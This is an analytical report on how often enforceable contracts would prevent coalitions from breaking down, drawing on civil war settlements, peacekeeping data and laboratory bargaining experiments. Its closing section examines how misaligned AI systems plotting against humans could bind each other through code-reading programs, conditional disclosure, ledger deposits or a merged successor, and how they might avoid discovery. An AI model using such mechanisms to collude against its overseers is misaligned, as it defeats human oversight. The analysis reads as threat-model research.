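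The evidence does not support even a rough range for the share of endings that contracts could have prevented. Makino and colleagues' 90% is only an upper limit on the share of endings that could count as failures, and it combines several causes. The studies of rivalry and opportunism show which ventures face a higher risk, but not how many ended because of either one.

Unlike members of military alliances or coalition governments, these firms already had contracts that courts could enforce, so any such share would measure only what an unbreakable promise adds to an ordinary legal one. Courts may already have prevented the simplest betrayals.

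## Civil war settlements with and without outside guarantees

Unlike firms in a partnership, the two sides in a civil war cannot take each other to court, because control of the courts is part of what they are fighting over. If they make peace, they form a coalition that has to share one government and usually one army. Sometimes an outside power or the United Nations (UN) promises to protect both sides while they do this. Comparing settlements with and without such a promise gives a rough measure of how much enforcement helps.

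Civil wars end in a negotiated settlement much less often than wars between states. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) found that 20% of civil wars from 1940 to 1990 ended this way, compared with 55% of wars between states. She attributed this difference to a commitment problem.

### Why disarming is dangerous

The two sides in a civil war have to live in the same country after making peace, so they must eventually disband or merge their forces. After that, neither can defend itself or make the other keep its promises. Two states that make peace can keep their armies, so if one later attacks, the other can fight about as well as before.

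Suppose rebels value a fair peace at 5, continued war at 3, and their own destruction at −40. Once they disarm, a government attack would destroy them. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the settlement is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 40 = 2.75 to them, so they keep fighting. The government may be sincere but cannot prove it. If foreign troops cut the risk to 2%, the settlement is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 40 = 4.1, and the rebels sign.

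Walter argued that disarming gradually only postpones the problem, because each side knows it will eventually be too weak to survive an attack, and its enemy can wait until then. As in Powell's model, promises can't be trusted because power is about to shift, but here the treaty itself causes the shift.

The guarantor's promise has to be believable too. Walter thought a guarantor needs something at stake in the country, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops posted at the camps where rebels gather to disarm.

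### How the negotiations ended

Walter examined 41 civil wars and found serious peace talks in 17 of them. She left out talks in which one side was only stalling or had already lost. A settlement counted as a success if it ended the war for at least five years.

| | Lasting settlement | War continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No guarantee | 2 | 9 |

The six guaranteed settlements were in Lebanon (1958 and 1976), the Dominican Republic (1965), Sudan (1972), Zimbabwe (1979) and Nicaragua (1989). Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970 reached settlements without a guarantor. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants had done most of the fighting, and in Yemen the royalists had to negotiate with tribal leaders for fighters before each large operation. Neither country had rival armies to disband, so making peace did not leave anyone more vulnerable to attack.

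Records of the talks also suggest that guarantees mattered to the negotiators. The Zimbabwean rebel leader Robert Mugabe said it was "really vital" that British and Commonwealth troops be at his fighters' assembly points, and his side signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 soldiers. In Uganda, the government and the rebels agreed in December 1985 to form a new national army and share seats on the ruling council. They wanted four countries to monitor the ceasefire, but Britain and Canada declined, and the two sides never carried out the terms.

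In her book *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended her data to 1992. In this larger dataset, about half of all civil wars had formal negotiations, and 62% of those negotiations produced a signed agreement. The combatants never implemented almost half of these agreements, so only about a third of negotiations brought peace.

Walter concluded that combatants have more trouble carrying out a deal than reaching one. Her figures support this only in part. Out of every 100 negotiations, about 38 ended without a signed agreement, and 29 of the 62 agreements signed (47%) later failed. Signed agreements failed at a higher rate than attempts to reach one, but more negotiations failed before signing than after. Some of those 38 may have failed because the combatants foresaw the danger of disarming. Others probably failed because the two sides wanted different things.

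### Did the guarantees keep the peace?

Walter's definitions made it easier for guarantees to have a perfect record. She counted a large foreign force as a guarantee "if they brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state", so a force that failed to bring peace might not have counted. In Chad, three African countries were supposed to supply a peacekeeping force under an August 1979 agreement, but the force did not arrive on time and the settlement collapsed. Walter recorded Chad as having no guarantee, but the case could also count as a failed guarantee.

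Lebanon is a doubtful case for another reason. Walter counted the 1976 agreement as a lasting settlement, but historians usually date the civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Syrian troops who were there to keep the peace fought Christian militias in Beirut in 1978.

In Sudan, the guarantee was little more than a promise by the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie that returning rebels would be safe. Ethiopian officers overthrew him in 1974, but the peace lasted until 1983. His promise may have mattered during the two years before his overthrow, when the rebels were most exposed, but the peace after 1974 had some other cause.

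Guarantors might also pick the settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter checked for this by looking only at the 17 wars with negotiations, and guarantees were still strongly linked to success, with a correlation of 0.78 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). But guarantors could still have favored the easier cases among those 17. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had systematically studied how third parties come to offer guarantees.

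A military stalemate was the only other factor that clearly predicted success once talks had begun, with a correlation of 0.49. Walter argued that this was because evenly matched sides have less to fear from a surprise attack. Another possible explanation gives enforcement a smaller role. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen argued in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that peace lasts when its terms match what each side could expect to win by fighting. In their study of ceasefires between states, those reached under outside pressure were more likely to fail.

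Suppose two factions agree to share a government equally, and each would win half of what they are fighting over if the war resumed. Since war is destructive, neither has a reason to resume fighting. If one faction would win 80%, it may soon demand new terms. An outside power that imposes an equal split despite this imbalance has to stay and enforce it, and the stronger faction will want to renegotiate when it leaves. Combatants who have fought to a stalemate are more likely to agree about their relative strength, so Werner and Yuen's argument fits Walter's result too.

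Wars of secession raise a different problem for Walter's theory. If rebels get their own state, both sides can keep their armies, so these wars should be easier to settle than others. Yet only one of the seven separatist wars in her data was settled, in Sudan, where the rebels accepted self-rule within the country. Walter suggested that governments refuse to give up territory because doing so would make them look weak to other enemies. If so, these wars continued because interests conflicted, and a guarantor could have done little about it.

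Guarantors can also bring rewards and threats that a contract would not. The United States had about 14,000 troops in Lebanon in 1958, and Syria sent 30,000 in 1976. Forces of that size can impose a peace on people who would not have chosen it. Walter admitted that this blurs the line between a negotiated settlement and an imposed one. The UN may also offer combatants other benefits. In *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes* (2021), a Ralph Bunche Institute podcast interview with Anjali Dayal about her research on failed missions, the host asked whether combatants turn to the UN for goods other than peace. If they do, a settlement might last because both sides value the UN's presence, even if neither fears the other.

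### Peacekeepers and renewed war

After 1989, the UN began sending peacekeepers to many more civil wars, which gave researchers more cases to compare. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since 1944. The results were at first unimpressive, with war resuming in 42% of the periods without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them.

UN peacekeepers rarely go to countries where one side has won outright, and peace tends to last longer there. Fortna's figures for the years after the Cold War show how this hides a difference:

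| How the war ended | War resumed without UN peacekeepers | War resumed with UN peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| One side won | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| No clear winner | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All wars | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

In almost half of the countries without UN peacekeepers, one side had clearly won the war, which lowered that group's overall rate of renewed war. Among wars with no clear winner, peace broke down less often where the UN sent peacekeepers. But the numbers are small, and two or three fewer renewed wars in the group without peacekeepers would have removed the difference.

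Fortna then found that peacekeepers of all kinds went to 11% of the countries where one side had won, over 60% of those with a peace treaty, and over 78% of those with only an informal truce. If they were choosing easy cases, they should have gone more often to countries with treaties than to those with truces. But they also tended to avoid countries with large armies, such as India and Nigeria, and it is less clear which way that affects the comparison.

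To separate the effect of peacekeepers from the difficulty of each case, Fortna estimated the hazard rate of renewed war while controlling for how the earlier war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed and several other conditions. This method also distinguishes a peace that fails after a few months from one that fails after 26 years, as Rwanda's did in 1990. She concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to lasting peace, and in her 2008 book, *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, she estimated that it cuts the risk of another war by more than half.

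Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild found in 2001 that third-party involvement made peace last substantially longer after negotiated settlements. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found that missions with large civilian staffs helped, but that traditional peacekeeping by lightly armed troops did not. Amitabh Dubey used Doyle and Sambanis's data in 2002 and found that the missions had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

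Opinion has since moved towards Fortna's view. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the statistical research and concluded that it had settled that peacekeeping works, so researchers should turn to how, when and why. Two of the three had written some of the main studies under review, so they were not neutral. At a Brookings (2021) event, Howard said that missions generally feel as if they are failing to the people working in them. Crises are frequent, and nobody can see what the country would be like without the peacekeepers.

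Peacekeepers have also failed badly, as when war returned to Angola and Rwanda after the agreements of the early 1990s despite the presence of UN missions. Walter's first study covered the period only up to 1990, so it did not include these cases. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a thesis from King's College London, found that promising to protect combatants works less well than sending troops with orders to step in.

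Another test of whether peacekeepers matter is what happens when they leave. In Laos and Vietnam, foreign forces withdrew after the agreements of 1973, and fighting soon resumed. In June 2023, Mali's military rulers told the UN to withdraw its peacekeepers, who had been there since 2013. Before the last of them left in December, the army was again fighting northern rebels who had signed a peace agreement in 2015, and the government formally ended the agreement in January 2024. The peacekeepers may have been holding the government back, or the government may have expelled them because it had already decided to fight.

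### Settlements that need less protection

Some settlements leave the two sides less exposed, so a weaker guarantor is enough. Sudan's 1972 agreement gave the south its own regional government with enough tax revenue to run it, and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Haile Selassie's promise was enough protection for the rebels. Lebanon's 1958 agreement, which created little more than a four-member coalition cabinet, relied on thousands of American troops.

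Nicaragua's 1989 settlement combined modest outside protection with terms that reassured both sides. The Contra rebels could settle in and police 23 self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country. The Sandinistas lost the election that followed, but General Humberto Ortega, brother of their leader Daniel Ortega, kept command of a reformed army. About 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers supervised the process.

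*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, by Mark Peceny and William Stanley, questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary and argues that outsiders helped to end the region's wars mainly by persuading the combatants to accept liberal political rules. Fortna's data give this view some support. After the Cold War, war resumed after one of seven unarmed observer missions, compared with five of twelve missions that used force to impose peace. But the UN and other organisations probably sent the armed missions to more dangerous places.

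Research also suggests that the terms of a settlement affect how long peace lasts. Hartzell and her colleagues found that peace lasted longer when threatened groups got control over their own territory. In *Fostering Peace After Civil War* (2009), Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun distinguished clauses that reduce fear, such as those that share political power, from clauses that make a return to war more costly, and found that settlements with more of either kind tended to last longer. In a second article, they argued that requiring combatants to share military information addresses a problem of private information by reducing uncertainty about each side's strength.

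However, combatants who expect peace to last may be more willing to write detailed clauses. Generous terms are not always enough without a guarantor. During its civil war, Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police units. The Ibos refused because they feared a massacre and had no outside protector. The government won the war in 1970.

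### How many failed settlements a contract would have saved

If r₀ is the failure rate without a guarantee and r₁ is the rate with one, the share of failures that the guarantee prevents is

1 − r₁/r₀

The answer depends heavily on which data we use:

| Comparison | Failed without a guarantee | Failed with one | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's 17 negotiations | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 100% |
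| The same, with Chad and Lebanon (1976) as failed guarantees | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 64% |
| Fortna's wars with no clear winner, UN peacekeepers only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 30% |

The 100% figure is too high, because it depends on generous coding and very few cases. The other two figures suggest that guarantees prevent between 30% and 65% of failures. Walter's later data suggest a similar share. Binding contracts would have prevented 29 of every 67 failures, or about 43%, if they had saved every signed agreement but no unsigned ones.

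These calculations assume that countries with and without guarantors were otherwise alike, and that a guarantee has the same effect as a binding contract. The figures are too low if peacekeepers go to harder cases or protect combatants less reliably than a binding contract would. They are too high if guarantors succeed partly by paying or threatening combatants, or if some combatants sign only to gain time to rearm, since those combatants would not have signed a binding contract.

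Commitment problems explain more of the failures of civil war settlements than of cartels or governments. Conflicts of interest come next, especially in wars of secession and in talks that never produced an agreement. Private information prolongs some wars when both sides expect to win. External causes, such as a neighbouring state arming one side, are hard to judge because neither Walter nor Fortna measured them.

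A reasonable range for the contract-preventable share is therefore 30% to 65%. This is higher than the 5% to 35% range for cartels, probably because a firm that trusts a cheating partner loses some sales, while a rebel army that disarms too early may not survive.

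## Laboratory experiments that add or remove enforceable contracts

An experimenter can randomly assign who gets an enforceable agreement while keeping the payoffs the same, whereas outside powers choose which civil war settlements to guarantee.

### Bargaining while power shifts

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's version of the argument that a shift in power leads to war. In the experiment, 72 students played in pairs, with $1 to share in each round. Player A offered B a share. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards. A would therefore be in the stronger position from the second round on and could not promise to forgo that advantage.

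For half the students, each round had a 70% chance of leading to another. A game lasted 3.33 rounds on average, and B could expect 0.7 × $3.33 − $0.20 = $2.13 from fighting at once. Even if A gave up the whole first dollar, B could count on only 24 cents in each later round, or $1.56 in all, so B should have fought. For the other half, the chance was 30%, so fighting was worth only 80 cents to B, who should have accepted any first offer of 73 cents or more.

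The students played the full set of games twice. The first time, B refused 54% of first offers in the long games and 55% in the short ones. The second time, B refused 63% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, of which B refused 61% in the long games and 35% in the short ones.

Tingley changed only how much the future mattered, so no one in this experiment had an enforceable contract. The short games still give a rough idea of what would happen if a contract removed the commitment problem. If that approximation is fair, the commitment problem caused 19% of all refusals in the long games (12 of every 63) and 43% of refusals of the more generous offers in those games (26 of every 61).

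Many of the other refusals happened because A offered too little. In the short games, the average offer the second time round was 63 cents, but B needed about 73.

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) varied private information and the commitment problem separately. Conflict became much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

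### Coin flips that bind and coin flips that don't

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) compared pairs of players who could make an enforceable agreement with pairs who could not. The 180 students were paired to compete for a prize of 100 laboratory francs, worth $4. Each player chose how many francs to spend on the fight. Spending more raised the chance of winning, but neither player got the francs back. Some pairs could avoid the fight by flipping a fair coin for the prize, but only if both players agreed, and the result was binding. The other pairs had to compete.

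In one version the two players were nearly equal, and one player's spending counted one and a half times as much as the other's. In theory both should spend 24 francs, and the stronger player should win 60% of the time. Fighting is worth 60 − 24 = 36 francs to the stronger player and 40 − 24 = 16 to the weaker one. The coin flip is worth 50 to each, so both should always choose it.

Pairs that could settle by a free, binding coin flip did so in only 60% of rounds. They had 75.8 of the 100 francs left on average after paying for any fighting, compared with 44.9 for pairs without a coin. The option of a coin flip therefore reduced the losses from fighting by 56%, but pairs that had it still lost about a quarter of the prize.

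The stronger player started most of the fights. One explanation is that refusing the coin was a mistake that cost the stronger player little, an average of 14 francs, or 56 cents. Some players may also enjoy winning for its own sake. Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments of this kind and found that in 28 of them players spent significantly more on fighting than theory predicts.

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let the loser of a coin flip reject the result. They put 198 students into pairs of equal strength, and each pair played 30 rounds, each for a prize of 100 francs ($1). Players who lost the flip could accept getting nothing or start a fight that would earn them 25 francs on average, so someone who cared only about money should always have fought.

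Losers still accepted the result 58% of the time when every pair had to see a coin flip, 61% when the coin was flipped only if both players asked for it, and 78% when both also had to pay 5 francs to see it.

| Rules | Rounds settled without a fight | Francs left to the pair out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No coin, nearly equal players | None | 44.9 |
| Binding coin, nearly equal players | 60% | 75.8 |
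| Non-binding coin, shown to every pair | 54% | 73.9 |
| Non-binding coin, on request | 41% | 71.0 |
| Non-binding coin, on request for a fee | 20% | 67.1 |

Fights were only slightly less common with the binding coin than with the free coins that either player could ignore. They took place in 40% of rounds with the binding coin and in 46% to 59% with the free ones, which suggests that making the coin binding would have prevented between 13% and 32% of the fights. This comparison is loose because the figures come from two experiments with different stakes and slightly different strengths.

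The gap was probably small because the partners in the non-binding game stayed together for all 30 rounds. A player who accepts a loss in one round can hope that the partner will accept one in a later round. Kimbrough and colleagues also left the last round out of their analysis because players behaved differently in it.

The fee made agreements more reliable but much rarer. When the coin was free, both players agreed to flip it in 71% of rounds, and 58% of those flips held. With the fee, both players agreed in only 26% of rounds, but 76% of the flips held. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signaled good intentions, and that players who did not mean to keep their word were less willing to pay. The 2015 journal version also reports that a costly choice to take part greatly reduced the commitment problem.

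Five of the pairs who never paid the fee still kept more than 90 francs per round without the coin, by spending very little on their fights. If both players spend 1 franc, each has an even chance of winning, so the fight works like a coin flip that costs the pair 2 francs.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, compared binding and non-binding agreements in one experiment. One player could offer the other money to avoid a fight. In theory, binding offers should always prevent conflict and non-binding offers never should. Binding offers reduced conflict, but about 30% of the players who received one turned it down. Non-binding offers also reduced conflict, but by less.

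### Paying a partner to cooperate

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 6 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, or cheat. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each makes a binding promise to pay the other 3 for cooperating.

- If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 6.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 8 − 3 = 5 and the cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3.
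- If both defect, nobody pays and each gets 4.

A player now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates (6 against 5) and by defecting if the other defects (4 against 3). The promises have removed the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner, but each player still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied games in which the two players had different payoffs. Players first chose binding payments, then played the dilemma knowing what each had promised. Every pair of payments that could in theory support cooperation also left mutual defection stable, as in the game above. Cooperation was much more common when players could make these payments, but it was far from universal.

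James Andreoni and Hal Varian had tried a similar method in 1999. Their subjects first played ordinary prisoner's dilemmas and cooperated about a quarter of the time. Once they could make binding offers to pay each other, they cooperated about half the time. If we count each defection as a failure, enforcement prevented about a third of the failures.

A promise to pay is weaker than a binding contract to cooperate, because either player can still defect and save the money. These experiments therefore probably understate what full enforcement would achieve. But both players would have to agree to a contract that forced them to cooperate, and players in these experiments often declined to promise enough money.

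### Groups that may create an enforcer

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let groups of players decide whether to have enforcement (*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, 2009). Each player could keep some money or put it into a common fund that benefited everyone. Before contributing, players chose whether to join an organisation, and those who joined then voted on whether to activate it. If they all voted yes, every member had to contribute, but outsiders could still choose how much to contribute.

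Suppose four players have 20 each, and every unit in the fund pays 0.4 to each of them. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If all four contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three agree to contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 0.4 × 60 = 24 each and the fourth gets 20 + 24 = 44. The three still get 4 more each than if nobody contributed, so in theory they should vote to enforce their agreement.

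Players often voted against creating an enforcer when some of the group had not joined. They gave up money rather than let someone else free-ride. Groups mostly created an enforcer when everyone had joined, and groups that could create one contributed more on average than groups that could not. Because enforcement was certain, the players who voted no were objecting to how the gain would be divided, and trust was not the obstacle.

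The members of the tin agreement faced a similar choice, since cutting their own exports also raised the price of Brazil's tin.

### Unequal players and a contested prize

The binding coin was less useful when one player was much stronger. In the theory behind the experiment, a player with probability p of winning should spend 100p(1 − p) francs on a fight for 100, so the fight is worth

100p − 100p(1 − p) = 100p²

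A fair coin flip is worth 50, so the stronger player should prefer it only if p² is below one half, that is, if the player's chance of winning, p, is below about 71%.

In a second version of the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, the stronger player's spending counted four times as much as the weaker player's. The stronger player should then win 80% of the time and get 64 francs from fighting, while the weaker one should get only 4. So only the weaker player should accept a fair coin flip instead of fighting.

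| | Nearly equal players | Very unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds settled by coin, in theory | 100% | 0% |
| Rounds settled by coin, in practice | 60% | 37% |
| Francs left without a coin | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Francs left with a coin | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| Share of the waste that the coin prevented | 56% | 47% |

Enforcement therefore helped less when the players disagreed about what split was fair. The difference in money was smaller than the difference in settlements because the unequal players spent less when they fought. That difference might have grown in a longer game. Stronger players became more likely to refuse the coin as the rounds passed, probably because they were learning that fighting was profitable.

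A coin weighted to give the stronger player the prize between 64% and 96% of the time would leave both players better off than fighting, so the strong players' refusals of the fair coin do not rule out a contract acceptable to both. In Fearon's terms, the fair coin lay outside the bargaining range. The experiment offered only the fair coin. Pairs who could choose the odds might have settled more often, or might have failed to agree on whether the stronger player's chance should be 70% or 90%.

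Unequal returns also cause arguments over who should contribute how much. If a common fund pays one member twice as much as the others, should she contribute twice as much, or the same? Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl studied such groups in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2013). Without punishment, contributions fell towards nothing in both equal and unequal groups. Letting members pay to punish each other is a weaker tool than a contract, but it was enough to sustain contributions in both. Different kinds of groups differed in how much they contributed and how they divided the contributions among members.

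Negotiations can also break down because only one side has the power to commit. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) describes an experiment based on a model by Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum. In their model, two parties negotiate over a shared project without knowing each other's costs, and a one-sided commitment makes agreement less likely.

Suppose two towns want a bridge that costs 100. One would pay up to 60 and the other up to 50, but neither knows the other's limit. If the first town irrevocably commits to paying only 45, the second will have to pay 55 and will refuse. Without the commitment, they could have split the cost equally.

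### Allies who later fight each other

Coalition members often have to divide what they win, and they may fight over it. *Brothers in Arms* (2013), by Changkuk Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath, reports an experiment on contests in which allies fought a common enemy. In some games, winning allies divided the prize by a fixed rule, and in others they had to fight each other for it.

The second fight should make victory less attractive. If two equal allies win 100 and split it evenly, each gets 50. If they fight over it, each should spend 25 on the fight and end up with 25 on average. Allies who expect this should put less effort into beating the enemy, so a contract that fixed the shares in advance should make the alliance stronger.

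Allied players free-rode on each other much less than theory predicts, even though they had no contact with one another. Expecting to fight each other over the prize later did not discourage them from working hard against the enemy. But their solidarity could disappear quickly once the enemy was gone.

This suggests that a coalition can reach its goal without a contract over the spoils, and that such a contract would matter mainly after the coalition has won. In the example it would save the allies 50 of the 100 they won. The four powers that defeated Napoleon likewise fell out only after he abdicated. But the students had not chosen their allies, and someone who expects to be robbed after victory may refuse to join.

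### Small stakes, short games and student players

Most of these players were students who spent about an hour in a laboratory. In the binding-coin experiment, the average student earned $24.90, of which $20 was a fee for taking part. A player who loses only a few cents by refusing a settlement has little reason to think hard about it. Some of the fights that theory does not predict may therefore be mistakes, which would be rarer with more money at stake. But larger stakes also make it more tempting to break a promise.

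The commitment problem also had a larger effect once players had more experience. In the first set of Tingley's games, the effect was clear only among offers of at least 70 cents, of which B refused 43% in the long games and 24% in the short ones. By the second set, that 19-percentage-point gap had grown to 26 points. Tingley also ran the long game with students in a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 points more likely to refuse first offers, though the plausible range ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would react to a longer future in the opposite way from students, but leaders might recognise the problem sooner.

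These experiments probably differ most from real coalitions in how much a betrayal hurts the victim. A student cheated by a partner loses a prize worth a dollar and meets the same partner again a minute later, which gives both a reason to cooperate. Rebels who are attacked after they disarm don't get another chance. The non-binding coin may have worked almost as well as the binding one because players lost so little when cheated and kept meeting each other. The experiments could therefore greatly understate the value of enforcement where victims can't recover from a single betrayal.

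Most of the games also had only two players, and the experimenters usually fixed the possible terms in advance. A lasting coalition has to agree on its terms, admit or exclude members, and adapt to events nobody foresaw. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions increase the benefit of enforcement than about how often real coalitions would fail without it.

### How many failures enforcement prevented

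Most of the failures that remained under enforcement came from conflicts of interest, mainly disputes over how to divide the gains. Strong players refused a fair coin flip, about a third of players rejected binding payments, and groups voted down an enforcer that would have let someone free-ride. Some of these refusals were probably mistakes. Commitment problems explain the extra refusals in Tingley's long games and many of the fights that followed a non-binding coin flip. Private information mattered little in Quek's experiment, and the laboratory rules excluded external causes.

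Binding contracts would have prevented between about 15% and 70% of the failures in these experiments. The low estimate compares the binding coin with the non-binding coin that every pair saw. The high estimate assumes that the roughly 70% of players who accepted binding payments would all have fought otherwise. The binding coin also gives intermediate estimates of 60% for nearly equal players and 37% for very unequal ones.

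The higher figures come from comparing an enforceable agreement with no agreement. Real partners can nearly always make an informal deal, so when they expect to keep meeting, the lower half of the range is a better guide to what enforcement adds. The upper half is more relevant where one betrayal would end the relationship.

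## Commitment mechanisms proposed for AI systems and experiments with AI agents

The students in those experiments could rely on the experimenter to enforce an agreement. Misaligned AI systems plotting against humanity could not go to court to enforce one, so they would need ways to bind themselves, and researchers have proposed several.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two players play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

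In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed letting each player submit a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the simplest one that works. In words, it is:

*If the other program's code is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the codes match and each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the codes don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

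The condition is essential because if Ann's program cooperated unconditionally, Bob's best reply would be to defect and get 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes the general point that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that plays their part in it and ignores the other's code.

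Matching the exact text is also fragile, since one extra space would make two programs defect even if both were written to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that a program called FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can each find such a proof, even if their code differs.

Caspar Oesterheld designed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, for example 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 100 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this design only 1% of the time.

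None of these programs settles how to divide a gain, because programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible split that gives each player at least what it could secure without the other's help. If two AI systems can share a gain of 10, and each submits a program that cooperates only on a 6–4 split in its own favour, the programs will read each other correctly and still not cooperate.

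### Revealing secrets on condition

In 1904 Russia underestimated Japan's army, so a binding promise would not have settled the dispute between the two countries. Di Giovanni and Clifton propose programs that can reveal private information as well as make commitments. A program reveals its information only to a partner whose program has committed to an agreed response.

They illustrate the idea with two countries close to war over territory worth 100. A war would cost each side 10. Country B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak.

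A weak B would accept 10, the amount it could expect from fighting, while a strong B would want at least 60. Offering 10 gives A 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 on average, while offering 60 gives it 40. So A offers 10, and if B is strong, they fight. A then gets 20 and B gets 60, although a 30–70 split would have been better for both.

B could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If A made a surprise attack on the weak site, A would gain 15 and B would lose 15. If A attacked the other site, A would lose 20. A would not attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average, but it would attack after an inspection. Even with a 30–70 split, B would end up with 70 − 15 = 55, less than the 60 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

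B can use a conditional program that reveals its private information only if A's program is committed to the 30–70 split and to leaving the weak point alone. This addresses the private information problem as well as the commitment problem, but it requires information that nobody can fake. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that current systems cannot do this, and they treat their result as an upper bound on how well agents could cooperate.

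### Contracts on a shared ledger

A smart contract is a program that runs on a ledger, a record that many computers keep and no single party can easily change. Coalition members could deposit something valuable, and the program would destroy the deposit of anyone who defected.

In the game above, a deposit of 3 would be enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator would bring 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector would bring 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. Any deposit larger than 2 would have the same effect.

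The ledger works only if defectors can be identified, though. It can record a missed payment, but not whether a member secretly warned the humans. The deposit also has to keep its value, which is doubtful if the coalition plans to overturn the economy that value depends on. Cryptographic signatures can prove who made a promise, but not that the signer will keep it.

### A jointly built successor

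Two AI systems could also build a new system together, give it a mixture of their goals and hand over their resources to it, a version of the merger that Wei Dai described. This is the only one of these mechanisms that changes what the parties want, because it leaves no separate members with conflicting goals. The new system can also decide cases that nobody foresaw, unlike a contract such as the one for the carmaker's brakes.

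The two systems still have to choose how to combine their goals, and a simple weighted sum may not give them what they expect. Suppose system A wants factories that make steel, system B wants factories that make glass, and fighting over 100 factories would leave A with 50 and B with 30. They build a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Each steel factory adds 0.6 to the successor's score and each glass factory only 0.4, so it makes all 100 produce steel, leaving B with nothing when fighting would have left it with 30.

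They could instead have the successor maximise

s^0.6 × g^0.4

where s is the number of steel factories and g the number of glass factories. The maximum is at 60 steel and 40 glass, which both prefer to fighting. But B will want a higher exponent for glass, so the division dispute continues in the design of the successor.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Cause of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
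| Programs that read code | Readable programs that really control what each party does | Commitment problem |
| Conditional disclosure | The same, and information nobody can fake | Commitment problem and private information |
| Ledger contract | Valuable deposits, and actions the ledger can detect | Commitment problem |
| Jointly built successor | Goals that both can write down and check, and a safe handover | Commitment problem and some conflicts of interest |

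None of them protects a coalition from external causes such as discovery by humans.

### Doubts about the mechanisms

The most basic doubt is that an AI system's code may reveal little about its behaviour. A loyal partner and a treacherous one can run on identical code, because the difference lies in billions of numbers learned in training. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, describe a policy held in neural activations as an opaque black box. They avoided the problem by having language models write short programs that played the games for them.

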